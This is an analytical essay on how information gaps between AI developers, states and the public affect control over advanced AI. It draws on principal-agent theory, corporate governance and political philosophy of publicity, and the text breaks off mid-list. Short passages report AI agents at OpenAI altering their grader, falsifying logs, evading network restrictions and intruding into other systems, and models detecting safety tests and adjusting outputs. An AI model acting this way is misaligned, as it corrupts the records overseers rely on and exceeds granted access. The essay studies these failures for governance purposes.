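# How information asymmetries between developers, states and the public affect control over advanced AI

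## Who decides about advanced AI, and what each party knows

Advanced AI models are general-purpose computer systems that a few organisations train with vast amounts of data and computing power. Most of those organisations are private companies. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026). A *developer* is any company or state body that trains such models, and a *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, whether or not the public can use it.

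Developers know things about their models that governments and citizens do not, and governments also keep some knowledge from developers, from each other and from their own citizens. These differences affect control because anyone who wants to redirect or halt AI development has to find out that something is wrong, have the power to intervene, and do so in time to make a difference. A person can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

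### The decisions and who can take or block them

Five decisions largely settle what a model ends up doing in the world:

- to train it, which commits the computing power and fixes much of what the model can do;
- to use it inside the company (*internal deployment*), for instance to write code or help build the next model;
- to release it, either as a paid service or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
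- to restrict it, by limiting who may use it and for what;
- to stop, whether that means ending a training run, switching off a running system or withdrawing a product.

Executives make all five decisions by default. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the executives. Shareholders elect the directors but seldom vote on anything as specific as a training run.

Governments, courts and voters work from outside the company. A home government can pass statutes, attach conditions to what it buys, and bargain with the company. OpenAI, for example, reached an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, and Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who would not be surprised if the company asked for changes should its structure get in the way of a stock-market listing. A foreign government can keep a model out of its own market. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can withdraw a non-compliant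 system from sale in Europe, but they cannot stop an American company from training it or using it in its own offices. This power also depends on national enforcement bodies, which most member states had not properly built by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

Courts act when someone brings a case, usually after a system is released. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but barred them from treating its score as decisive. It ruled without being able to check the program's method, which was a trade secret. Voters have even less direct influence. They choose legislators, who control budgets, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) identifies budgets as the lever over military AI programmes.

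Most of these outside powers apply at release or later. Developers train models and use them internally on their own premises, and a government will struggle to restrict a model it doesn't know exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the release inevitable. So the people with the earliest chance to block something are mostly insiders.

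### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

An *information asymmetry* exists when one party knows something relevant that another does not. For example, when a dentist recommends a filling, the patient cannot see the tooth and has to take the dentist's word for it.

Economists distinguish two kinds of information asymmetry. *Hidden knowledge* is a fact that one party knows and another cannot observe. The standard example is the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 article "The Market for Lemons", which Econlib summarises. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a lower price to allow for that risk. Because this price is too low for owners of good cars, some of them keep their cars, and the average quality of those left on sale falls. *Hidden action* is conduct that another party cannot observe. For example, a driver with theft insurance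 stops locking the car, and the insurer sees the claim but not that the car was left unlocked.

AI involves both hidden knowledge, such as what an unreleased model can do, and hidden action, such as how carefully a developer tests it. The two need different remedies. An honest document or an outside test can reveal a capability. Carelessness leaves less of a trace, so an outsider has to watch the work as it happens or give the developer a reason to be careful when no one is watching.

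### From the public to the machine

In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a relation that he thought ran through almost all economic life, in which an *agent* chooses among possible actions and the choice affects a *principal* on whose behalf the agent acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economists Jensen and Meckling's breakdown of the costs of such delegation. The principal pays for monitoring, the agent pays to give assurances, and a residual loss remains because even a monitored agent sometimes decides differently than the principal would have.

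Principal-agent relations in AI form a chain. The public delegates to the state, the state leaves building AI to developers, and developers hand tasks to AI systems. Each party is the principal of the next. The chain also includes smaller links, such as the one between a company's board and its executives.

Knowledge is uneven within the state. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) recalls a long-standing theme of administrative law that specialist agencies know more about their field than the legislatures that created them or the courts that review them, and that they sometimes drift from their public purpose, for example when the industry they regulate captures them. A citizen who relies on a legislator to oversee the agency that oversees a developer therefore learns about the developer only through two intermediaries.

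The principal–agent model fits the state and the developer only loosely. Governments did not hire the frontier companies to build their AI systems, so a government lacks a principal's ordinary tools, such as terms of engagement and the right to dismiss, except where it is a customer. Kim contrasts this with the early internet, which began as a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies set its protocols and universities built it with public money, so the state had inside knowledge of the technology. Private firms built the foundations of today's AI themselves, and in Kim's account governments thereby lost both influence over the technology and knowledge of where it was heading.

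At the last link, the developer or the user is the principal and the machine is the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a purchasing system that places forty orders, where the owner sees the orders but not the steps and reasoning behind them. Giving the system more freedom reduces review but raises the residual loss. Whether such systems also pursue aims of their own is a separate question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) held that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and attributed the problem to badly specified objectives and systems that exploit loopholes in them. Five months later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. This does not establish what the agents were pursuing, if anything, but falsifying a log is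 a clear case of hidden action, and it corrupts the record that a human principal would use to check the agent's work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that information asymmetry would remain even if better instruments let people observe everything inside an AI system, because seeing a system's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent and monitoring costs money. If checking were free, there would be much less reason to delegate at all. The cost argument seems stronger because it would still hold after a breakthrough in reading models' internals.

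### What each party knows

Parties lower in the chain know more in some respects than those above them, but states and citizens also know things that developers do not.

| Party | What it knows that the others mostly do not | What it mostly cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | What unreleased models can do; current and planned training runs; internal test results and near misses; safeguards that staff skipped; how customers use the product | The plans of hostile states and criminal groups; classified weapons knowledge; what rival developers hold back |
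| States | Threat intelligence on hackers, terrorists and foreign AI programmes; classified weapons knowledge; their own military and intelligence uses of AI; rules and enforcement in preparation | The inside of a developer's laboratory, beyond what the developer shares or the law extracts |
| The public | How systems behave in ordinary workplaces, clinics and homes; harms that nobody reported; specialist expertise in universities and civil society; which risks people are willing to bear | Most of what developers and states know, including whether somebody has already raised an alarm |

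The developers' row largely follows *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which lists what companies could usefully report and to whom. The paper proposes sharing details of training runs only with governments, because those details are commercially sensitive, and sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, other developers and independent experts.

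Their proposal also shows why the states' row matters. When a developer reports a new biological or cyber capability, national security experts in government can ask for further tests or safeguards. Developers and governments may each be unable to judge the danger alone. A company may be able to measure precisely how well its model answers questions about a pathogen without knowing whether those answers supply the step that a real weapons programme is missing. An official with access to classified material might know which step is missing but not know that the model exists.

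### Asymmetry and shared ignorance

With frontier models, often nobody knows the answer, although every entry in the table presupposes that somebody does. Developers train larger models, observe what emerges and adjust, so the trajectory is, in Kim's words, "being discovered, not designed". If a company does not know what its model will do in an unfamiliar setting, ordering it to hand over its files will not reveal the answer. Publication may still help a little, because more researchers can then work on the question.

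Rost's paper is the most careful attempt to sort out which gaps disclosure can close. It compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, or proposed as models for it, and finds a different kind of opacity in each:

- *Proprietary* opacity is plain secrecy. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that a trained reviewer could assess if its owner opened it up. Disclosure works.
- *Complexity* opacity comes from volume. The US Food and Drug Administration can review any one of the more than 1,250 AI medical devices it has authorised, but the whole portfolio strains it. Disclosure helps in part.
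- *Regulatory* opacity arises when standards bodies turn a law's broad terms, such as "fairness", into technical specifications away from public view. Here too disclosure helps in part.
- *Epistemic* opacity means that no method of checking exists. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges. Testers can show that an AI model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one.
- *Adversarial* opacity appears when the system under test responds to the test. Rost cites evidence that frontier models detect safety evaluations with accuracy approaching 80% and adjust their outputs.
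- *Self-referential* opacity exists when the body under oversight also designs the oversight, runs it and interprets the results. Rost's example is the voluntary safety commitments of the AI companies.

Disclosure fails for the last three, for different reasons. Epistemic opacity is the closest to shared ignorance, because nobody has an answer to disclose. In the adversarial case, an evaluator could have full access to a model's weights and training logs and still be unable to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. In the self-referential case, a company could publish every test result it has, and still no outside body would be entitled to call the results unacceptable. Rost therefore objects to treating AI oversight as ordinary information asymmetry, because that framing assumes the principal would understand the agent's conduct once given the facts.

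The evidence behind this scheme is thin. Rost alone rated the six cases, using his own framework, and he grants that he cannot tell from them whether oversight weakens because models grow more capable or because the institutions around the most capable models are young and voluntary. That uncertainty casts doubt on his claim that the harder kinds of opacity come with greater capability, but it matters much less for the distinctions between the kinds, which hold whatever causes each one.

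### Knowledge, authority and the capacity to act

People who know about a problem may still be unable to do anything about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Three cases show how each part of this capacity can be missing.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had full access to its AI systems but did not understand what they were doing. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI owned the machines and could have halted the evaluations at any time. Its engineers noticed some of the unauthorised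 traffic in May but did not recognise its significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

The UK's AI Security Institute lacks authority over developers. Ministers set it up in 2023, without legislation, to test frontier models before release. It has expert staff and has published evidence of models completing expert-level cybersecurity tasks. But according to Rost, in early 2026 it could not compel a developer to hand over a model, require changes to one, or block a release it considered unsafe. Developers gave it access voluntarily and could withdraw that access at any time.

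The collapse of the bank Credit Suisse over a weekend in 2023 shows a failure of *capacity to act in time*. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had voiced concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. Limited legal powers may also have contributed, since FINMA afterwards argued that its powers had needed strengthening.

Rost observes that a regulator can order a system switched off without knowing how it works inside. Deciding when to do so is harder. Kolt and colleagues say that any government body receiving reports from developers must keep the information secure, understand it, have the resources and legal power to respond, and be independent enough to be willing to. A reporting law such as California's SB 53, which requires reports of certain incidents, can give such a body information without ensuring that it meets any of these conditions.

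### One company's decision rights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its voting arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

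Two special shares carry most of the power at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has the single Class F share, with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Neither share carries any right to profits. Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each. Class N shares, which go mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, have no vote except where the law requires one. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders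 cannot agree, however, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which gives public investors a say. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. But under the company's IPO filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). They influence the company mainly by appointing directors. To halt a training run that the executives wanted, the trustees would need directors willing to overrule the executives, and if the board had none, appointing them would take time.

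The trust's influence over the board also depends on whether its seats are filled. Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven board seats. The trust could fill four, but one of those was vacant. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. According to the same post, the company must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, so the trustees learn of them when their authority might still be useful.

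The security of the trust is disputed. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. In early October, loops could not confirm the mechanism because the trust agreement was not public. After the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees hold a class of shares that lets them vote only on certain matters, so the trust's strength depends a good deal on what those matters are.

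### Publishing who can say no

Outsiders can learn from a chart of a developer's share classes who picks its directors, but not who can halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power to stop something, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. These powers include blocking a training run above a stated amount of computing power, blocking the release of a model above a stated capability level, and keeping AI agents inside a closed test environment. The map is part of an answer to three wider questions: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

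They argue for starting with publication because one company can do it alone. Publishing reveals how the company makes decisions but not what its models can do, so a rival gains little from it, and it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The next step would be a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, followed by legislation.

Publishing such a map does not by itself give anyone new authority, and a company that drew up its own would still be overseeing itself in Rost's sense. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and add that organisations often adopt impressive procedures and then work around them. They therefore want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, and they want companies that have never used or tested one to say so. As far as they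 could see, no frontier developer had, as of October 2026, described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

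## When political philosophy permits power to be used in secret

Even if a developer published who within the company can block its decisions, it would still face the older question of how much of its power it may use without telling the people affected. Philosophers have mostly asked this about governments, and their answers need some adjustment before they apply to a company.

Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it. In internal tests, the model finds unknown flaws in browsers, operating systems and hospital software used by hundreds of millions of people, and writes working programs to exploit them. The company could disclose that the model exists, what it can do in general terms, the particular flaws, who may use it and for what, or the rule by which the company decides all this. These disclosures carry very different risks. Publishing the rule would help almost no attackers,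 while publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help any attacker who reads the notice. The danger in publishing the flaw is an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

### Kant's test: could the policy survive an announcement?

In an appendix to "Perpetual Peace" (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political action, an early form of what philosophers now call the *publicity principle*. It applies to the maxim of an action, meaning the rule on which the person acts. His argument runs roughly like this:

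1. Justice has to be something that people can know publicly, so anyone who claims a right must be able to state the claim in public.
2. Some maxims work only while they stay secret, because announcing them would provoke everyone's opposition.
3. If we can foresee that everyone would oppose a maxim, without knowing anything about the particular people, the cause can only be the injustice with which it threatens them.
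4. So a maxim that could not survive an announcement is unjust.

One of Kant's cases is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land cuts the large state's territory in two. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it.

Kant's publicity test requires only that a rule could be made public, not that anyone publish it. Because it applies to the rule and not to each act under the rule, it leaves room for a good deal of secrecy in practice. Passing the test also proves little about whether a rule is just, since, as Kant noted, a ruler with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans.

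The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) raises two objections. The first is that Kant never specified how general the maxim should be. "The police will raid this address on Tuesday" defeats itself once announced, but "the police may plan raids without announcing the date" does not. The software company could exploit this by choosing a more general description of the same conduct. "We will keep our best hacking tool secret so that nobody regulates it" would not survive an announcement, but "We withhold information when we judge that disclosing it would do harm" would.

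The other objection is that a policy can defeat itself without being unjust. The legal philosopher David Luban proposes that self-defeat counts against a policy only if the people who would frustrate it have morally good grounds for doing so, a suggestion the encyclopedia calls sound. This improves the test considerably. Criminals would frustrate a repair programme by racing to use the flaws, but their reaction is no evidence that the programme is unjust. A hospital, however, would have good moral grounds for objecting to a private company keeping a working attack on the hospital's systems for commercial advantage.

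So under the repaired version, the company does not have to tell anyone about the model, but it needs a rule that is specific enough to exclude something and that it could defend to the people who run the software.

### Bentham: what an audience does to the powerful

Jeremy Bentham wanted actual disclosure. In *On Publicity*, he wrote that "Secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy" and concluded that no regular government should make a system of it. He reasoned that people with power are always tempted to misuse it and resist better when others are watching, so they should work in view unless some specific harm outweighs the gain. He allowed exceptions, including for disclosures that would help an enemy or needlessly injure the innocent, but he kept them narrow. One of his peace proposals, reproduced in Slought's *Perpetual Peace a Plan for Peace*, was against secrecy in Britain's foreign department,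 where he thought it "altogether useless".

In *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), Bruno reads Bentham as holding that trust and distrust of officials go together. Publicity expresses suspicion of officials, but it also gives the public some basis for trusting them, because people can inspect what they do.

If this view is extended from assemblies to a company with comparable power, the company would have to tell the general public that the model exists, roughly what it can do and who is using it. It could keep the flaws themselves secret under the exception for disclosures that would help an enemy, but only until someone had fixed them.

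The first of two serious replies comes from *The Transparency Paradox* (The American Interest, 2015), which argues that disclosure often serves people other than the voters it is meant for: businesses learn what their competitors are doing, the media get an entertaining story, and the losers of a legislative battle get another chance to reverse the result. A notice that a company has an outstanding hacking model would interest its competitors and any intelligence service deciding which company's model weights to steal.

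The other reply is that the public has limited attention and couldn't judge the matter anyway. John Stuart Mill, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought publicity didn't depend on a competent audience, because merely having to explain their conduct pushes people to act in ways they can decently defend. Jon Elster, a political theorist, adds that speakers who must hide their selfish motives in public may come to hold the principles they profess.

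The evidence on this is mixed. Daniel Naurin, cited in the same entry, found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than behind closed doors, the opposite of what Elster would predict. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bank advisers became less willing to dissent when they knew the minutes would be published. Similarly, if a developer's safety committee published its minutes, an engineer who doubted a senior colleague's reassurance might keep quiet. This is a good reason to keep some deliberations private, but not the committee's decisions.

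### Sidgwick's hidden rules and Rawls's public ones

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged acts by the happiness they produce, defended some uses of secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that an act might be right if done secretly and yet wrong to recommend openly. Occasional lies might do good, for example, but if everyone knew that lying was sometimes permissible, people would become less reluctant to lie. He added that the belief that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret, among what he called an "enlightened few".

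Executives could reason the same way about the software example. They might believe the world is safer if nobody knows what their model can do, and safer still if nobody knows they believe this.

John Rawls's publicity condition rules out such reasoning. Rawls held that in a just society everyone knows the principles that govern its main institutions, and knows that everyone else does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the condition into three parts. The principles must not depend on anyone's ignorance. They must be definite enough for people to find out what the principles require of them. And others must be able to verify compliance, at least in aggregate, as we can tell whether people in a town generally refrain from littering without watching each of them.

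Rawls and his defenders give several reasons for making principles of justice public. People can freely endorse only constraints they understand, citizens who can see one another doing their part share in a common achievement, and institutions last longer when people can see that they are just.

Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so his condition applies to the legislature before the company. Lawmakers would have to make a public rule on what a developer must do when it finds a dangerous capability. The company would then have to give regulators and the public evidence that it follows the rule, without publishing any individual flaw.

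G. A. Cohen objected that justice often has to rely on good faith. In wartime Britain everyone was supposed to "do his bit", and it would be absurd to reject that ethos because nobody could say exactly how much sacrifice it required. Defenders of Rawls can concede such cases and still ask for public standards when compliance requires more sacrifice relative to its benefits, since people making large sacrifices reasonably want to know that others are making them too. That concession doesn't help an AI developer much, because good faith is least adequate when caution requires a large sacrifice. A company that holds a model back can lose months of its lead, so a cautious company has a strong reason to want proof that its rivals are being cautious as well.

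### Thompson: secrets that citizens can authorise

Democracies keep secrets, often with voters' approval. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, treats this as a conflict within democracy. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for what they cannot see, yet some policies that citizens would choose work only if the details stay hidden. Unmarked police cars are a standard example, because publishing a list of their number plates would make them useless.

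His solution is to let officials keep the content of a policy secret if the decision to keep it secret is public. Voters and their representatives can openly debate whether the police should have unmarked cars, set limits on their use, and change their minds later, all without knowing the number plates. Officials can also publish the details once the need for secrecy has passed, so that citizens can at least judge them afterwards.

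All this assumes that citizens know there is a secret. Legal scholars call a secret *shallow* if outsiders know that something is being withheld, and *deep* if they do not know even that. Announcing "We have a model that we are not releasing because it can break widely used software" creates a shallow secret, while saying nothing about the model creates a deep one. Outsiders who know that a secret exists can argue about it, demand an inspection or pass a law, but they have no reason to do so if they are unaware of it.

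An intermediate case is the Glomar response, in which an American agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the practice if the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place. Citizens then know that such secrets may exist, even if they don't know about a particular one. Sidgwick's doctrine fails that condition because it also hides the policy of secrecy from the public.

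On Thompson's view, someone with the authority to do so must decide publicly what developers may withhold, from whom and for how long. The software company cannot authorise its own secrecy, even by announcing it. It would have to tell the public that it holds information of an authorised kind, tell an overseer what that information is, and tell the maintainers about the flaws in their software. If no law authorises the secrecy, the closest the company can get to meeting Thompson's requirement is to state publicly what it is withholding and why, and invite the legislature to decide.

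Voters who approve a category of secrets cannot check whether a particular secret belongs in it. They may agree to unmarked police cars and never learn that an officer used one to follow his former wife. Elections don't solve this because, as Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, they discipline rulers only if voters and rival candidates have the information to judge performance. An inspector with full access could check the secret against the rule, but citizens would then have to trust the inspector. Making the rule public while keeping its uses secret therefore reduces how much citizens must take on faith but does not eliminate it.

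In an emergency, there may be no time for a parliament to debate. If criminals are already using one of the flaws, for example, the company may have to act within hours. Legislators can partly solve this problem by authorising a type of secrecy in advance, as they do for police operations, but they cannot do this for a danger that nobody has imagined.

Emergency arguments tend to merge the question of whether secrecy is necessary with the question of whether it is legitimate. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska examines governments' claim that secrecy is necessary when a state's basic interests are at stake, and argues that necessity does not make it legitimate. The company might therefore be right to stay silent for a week and still lack any authority to do so. It would then owe somebody an account afterwards.

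### Dahl and Estlund on rule by those who know

A developer's staff might say that all this misses the point. They understand the model and the public doesn't, so they should decide. This is an argument for *guardianship*, rule by people said to have superior knowledge in place of democratic decision. Plato gave the classic version. The American political scientist Robert Dahl took it up in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), because he thought that decisions about nuclear strategy had already passed to a small group beyond effective democratic control. In outline, the argument is:

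1. Governing a dangerous technology well takes moral understanding, a commitment to the common good and technical knowledge.
2. Only a few people have all of these to the necessary degree.
3. Those few should therefore decide.

Dahl mainly disputed premise 2. Most citizens lack technical knowledge, but having it does not give someone moral judgement. A weapons physicist can estimate how many people a strike would kill, but her training doesn't help her decide whether anyone should threaten one. Even strategic advice depends on guesses about how an enemy will behave and how much risk is tolerable, which no science settles. Experts are also often no better informed than other people outside their own field.

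The same gap appears in the software example. The engineers can measure how reliably the model breaks into a hospital's systems, but somebody still has to decide who bears which risk. That means deciding whether to tell the hospital at once, when it may be unable to repair the flaw and the warning may leak, or later, when an attacker may have found the flaw independently. It also means deciding whether an intelligence agency may be told about the flaw first.

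Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay committed to the common good. Citizens cannot check guardians whose actions they cannot see, or remove them without a vote. A patient who follows a doctor's advice hasn't accepted a guardian, because she can seek another opinion or refuse the treatment. Democracies may delegate to experts in the same way, provided they can take the decision back. Luban, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that even if only a few people have wisdom and only a few hold power, they need not be the same people. Companies promote people for things like building products and raising money, and it would be lucky if this also selected for judgement about public risk.

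In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund disputes the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. Even if some people do know best, it doesn't follow that the rest of us must obey them, because authority over other people needs a justification that they could accept from any reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. The experts might also share a bias that does more harm than their expertise does good. This worry is easy to apply to a company whose staff hold its shares.

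In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) also argues that competence alone does not give anyone the right to rule. He holds that only people whom the political community has authorized may exercise power, even if others would exercise it wisely and well.

On Dahl's view, the company must tell elected representatives enough for them to make the choices about risk, and leave the technical work to experts whom those representatives can dismiss. Estlund's objection has fewer implications for disclosure. It mainly requires the company to show what gives it the authority to decide for everybody else, and having the best understanding is not sufficient.

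Defenders of guardianship can reply that results matter more than permission. Some philosophers hold that the right to rule depends only on ruling well, and a voter whose bank account was protected because experts acted quickly may not care who authorised them. Defenders can add that most citizens will never study software security. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested that perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens could deliberate on a single issue for a year and then announce their conclusions. Such a body could sensibly decide what the rule for dangerous capabilities should be, but it would be too slow to deal with a flaw that criminals might find within days. The need for speed therefore supports letting experts handle particular cases, but not letting them write the rules.

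### Pettit on kind masters

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would see a problem even if the company repaired every flaw, attacked nobody and never changed its mind. He understands freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her, even power that its holder uses kindly. The traditional illustration is a slave whose gentle master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose.

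According to Pettit, a power stops being dominating when the people subject to it control it; the holder's good intentions are not enough. A developer that could break into most of the world's computers, and that nobody outside could review or overrule, would dominate everyone who uses those computers. The developer's good character would make an attack less likely but would not end the domination.

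Rost applies this to institutions by asking whether the people affected by decisions can, in practice, challenge, review and override them. He rated six oversight arrangements by this test, and none earned his top mark. American regulation of AI medical devices scored highest, since doctors may disregard a device's recommendation and patients can seek another diagnosis. The frontier companies' voluntary commitments scored lowest, since the companies can revise them on their own and, in his judgement, people affected by a release have no means of contesting it. These are one analyst's ratings, but the facts behind the lowest one are fairly clear.

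This view requires more than Bentham's. The company must tell a body that can stop it, early enough for the stop to matter, and the people who depend on the software must have a way to complain to that body. Telling the public without creating such a power would leave people as dominated as before.

Lazar's strong objection to Pettit is that nobody can eliminate the possibility that one party will interfere with another, and that trying to would be undesirable. He prefers to reduce the *risk* of wrongful interference, and he thinks "domination" combines concerns about liberty, equality and collective self-rule that are clearer when kept apart. The same worry arises in practice, because any agency strong enough to stop the company could misuse that strength, perhaps by taking the model for its own spies. Pettit can answer that citizens may control an agency through courts and elections in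 ways they cannot control a private firm. The strength of that answer depends on the country and on how much the agency keeps secret.

### Lazar on who is owed an explanation

Lazar's own theory concerns people who use AI to govern. By governing he means deciding, applying and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, which private platforms do as well as states. He evaluates such power by asking what it is for, how its holders use it, and who gave them the right. His argument goes as follows:

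1. Power over others is in tension with their liberty, their equality and their collective self-rule.
2. To answer that tension, power needs more than good aims. Its holders must follow proper procedures and have authority from the governed.
3. People cannot enforce procedures, or give and withdraw authority, if they have no way of telling how power is used and by whom.
4. So those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the people they govern.

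Lazar supports the third step with a story about a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. She may be a constable, but she can't prove it, and he thinks the town has given her no authority. He compares authorisation to consent, which also loses its force when people don't know what they are agreeing to.

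Lazar thinks that those who hold power owe explanations first to the whole political community, since its members authorise that power and their equality is at stake. The usual view is that explanations are owed mainly to the individual a decision affects, such as a loan applicant whom a bank turns down. On Lazar's account, a government or company therefore doesn't have to explain every decision, but it must be able to do so when asked, in terms that let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether it is using power properly. It doesn't have to describe the inner workings of a neural network. Citizens need to know which rules applied, what evidence the decision was based on, whether similar cases were treated similarly, which people were responsible, and how their authority traces back to the public.

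His example of a useful explanation is Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent debt notices to thousands of people on benefits. A court case revealed that the system had improperly averaged people's incomes, an error people could recognize without understanding advanced mathematics.

While the model sits unused, the software company has power but arguably isn't governing anyone. It starts governing when it decides who gets access, which maintainers hear about flaws first and which countries wait, because those decisions set the terms on which other people are secure. Lazar's view would require the company to tell the public what those terms are, who chose them and by what authority, but the list of flaws could stay with the people repairing them.

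Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that this is acceptable in medicine because trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctors' interests broadly match theirs. He thinks these conditions are often missing when companies or agencies use AI to exercise power. The software company partly meets the first condition, since outsiders can test whether a repair closes a flaw. But they have no comparable test of whether the company chose fairly whom to warn, and its interests differ from those of a rival whose product it has just learned to break.

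Lazar allows for limited attention by asking only that a competent citizen could find out, not that everyone does. In practice, it may be enough for a few journalists, academics and legislators to look closely. This makes his demand realistic, but most people would again rely on intermediaries.

### Superintelligence and the people exposed to it

The theories so far treat AI as one more instrument of power. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) ask what would change if machines came to far surpass human abilities in all areas. They look for shifts in priorities that people with many different starting views should accept, without defending any particular moral theory or method of collective choice. For example, the prospect of vastly greater wealth might give you reason to care more about economic equality than you do now, or to care about different aspects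 of it.

The results have conflicting implications for secrecy. The need for speed favours concentrated control, because new international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to build, and a dangerous capability could spread much faster. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want drastic stabilising measures to be possible in time *if* the world would otherwise fail to coordinate and suffer a catastrophe. Such measures might include intensive global surveillance or the strict suppression of dangerous scientific knowledge. They also want the benefits of AI to arrive soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them, which counts against slow deliberation.

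Inclusion is a reason against using power in secret. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk from superintelligence without having agreed to it, so fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if it goes well. They also favor spreading power widely, arguing that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

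In the software example, the concern for stability requires the company to inform whoever can contain the danger, and possibly nobody else. The concern for fairness entitles everyone who depends on the software to some benefit, such as free repairs. Because fairness in this sense is about compensation, a secret project could expose the whole world to danger, tell the girl nothing, and still satisfy it by later sharing its profits generously. Pettit and Lazar would both say that she had been wronged, since she never had any say over the risk. I think this is where their views differ from the fairness view, and it is why a developer cannot settle what it owes the public by promising to be generous.

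The appeal to catastrophe also depends on there being an emergency in fact, and somebody has to judge whether there is one. If only the developer has seen the evidence, that judgment falls to the developer, which would be freed from oversight by finding an emergency. It could show the evidence to a few outsiders with the authority to disagree, with little delay and without publishing any flaws.

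## Arguments for and against building advanced AI in secret

Building an advanced model in secret could make a catastrophe more likely or make everyone safer, whether or not the developer has a right to do it. The arguments about these effects mostly concern accidents, theft, races between developers and seizures of power.

### What a developer can be open about

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree. A laboratory could go as far as putting always-on microphones in its meeting rooms, though none did. He considers openness about:

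- *source code and science*, meaning programs, algorithms and research findings, which help other people build similar systems;
- *data*, which also helps a rival, though it lets outsiders check what a model learned from;
- *safety methods*, which make a rival's system safer if the rival copies them;
- *capabilities*, meaning what the developer's systems can do;
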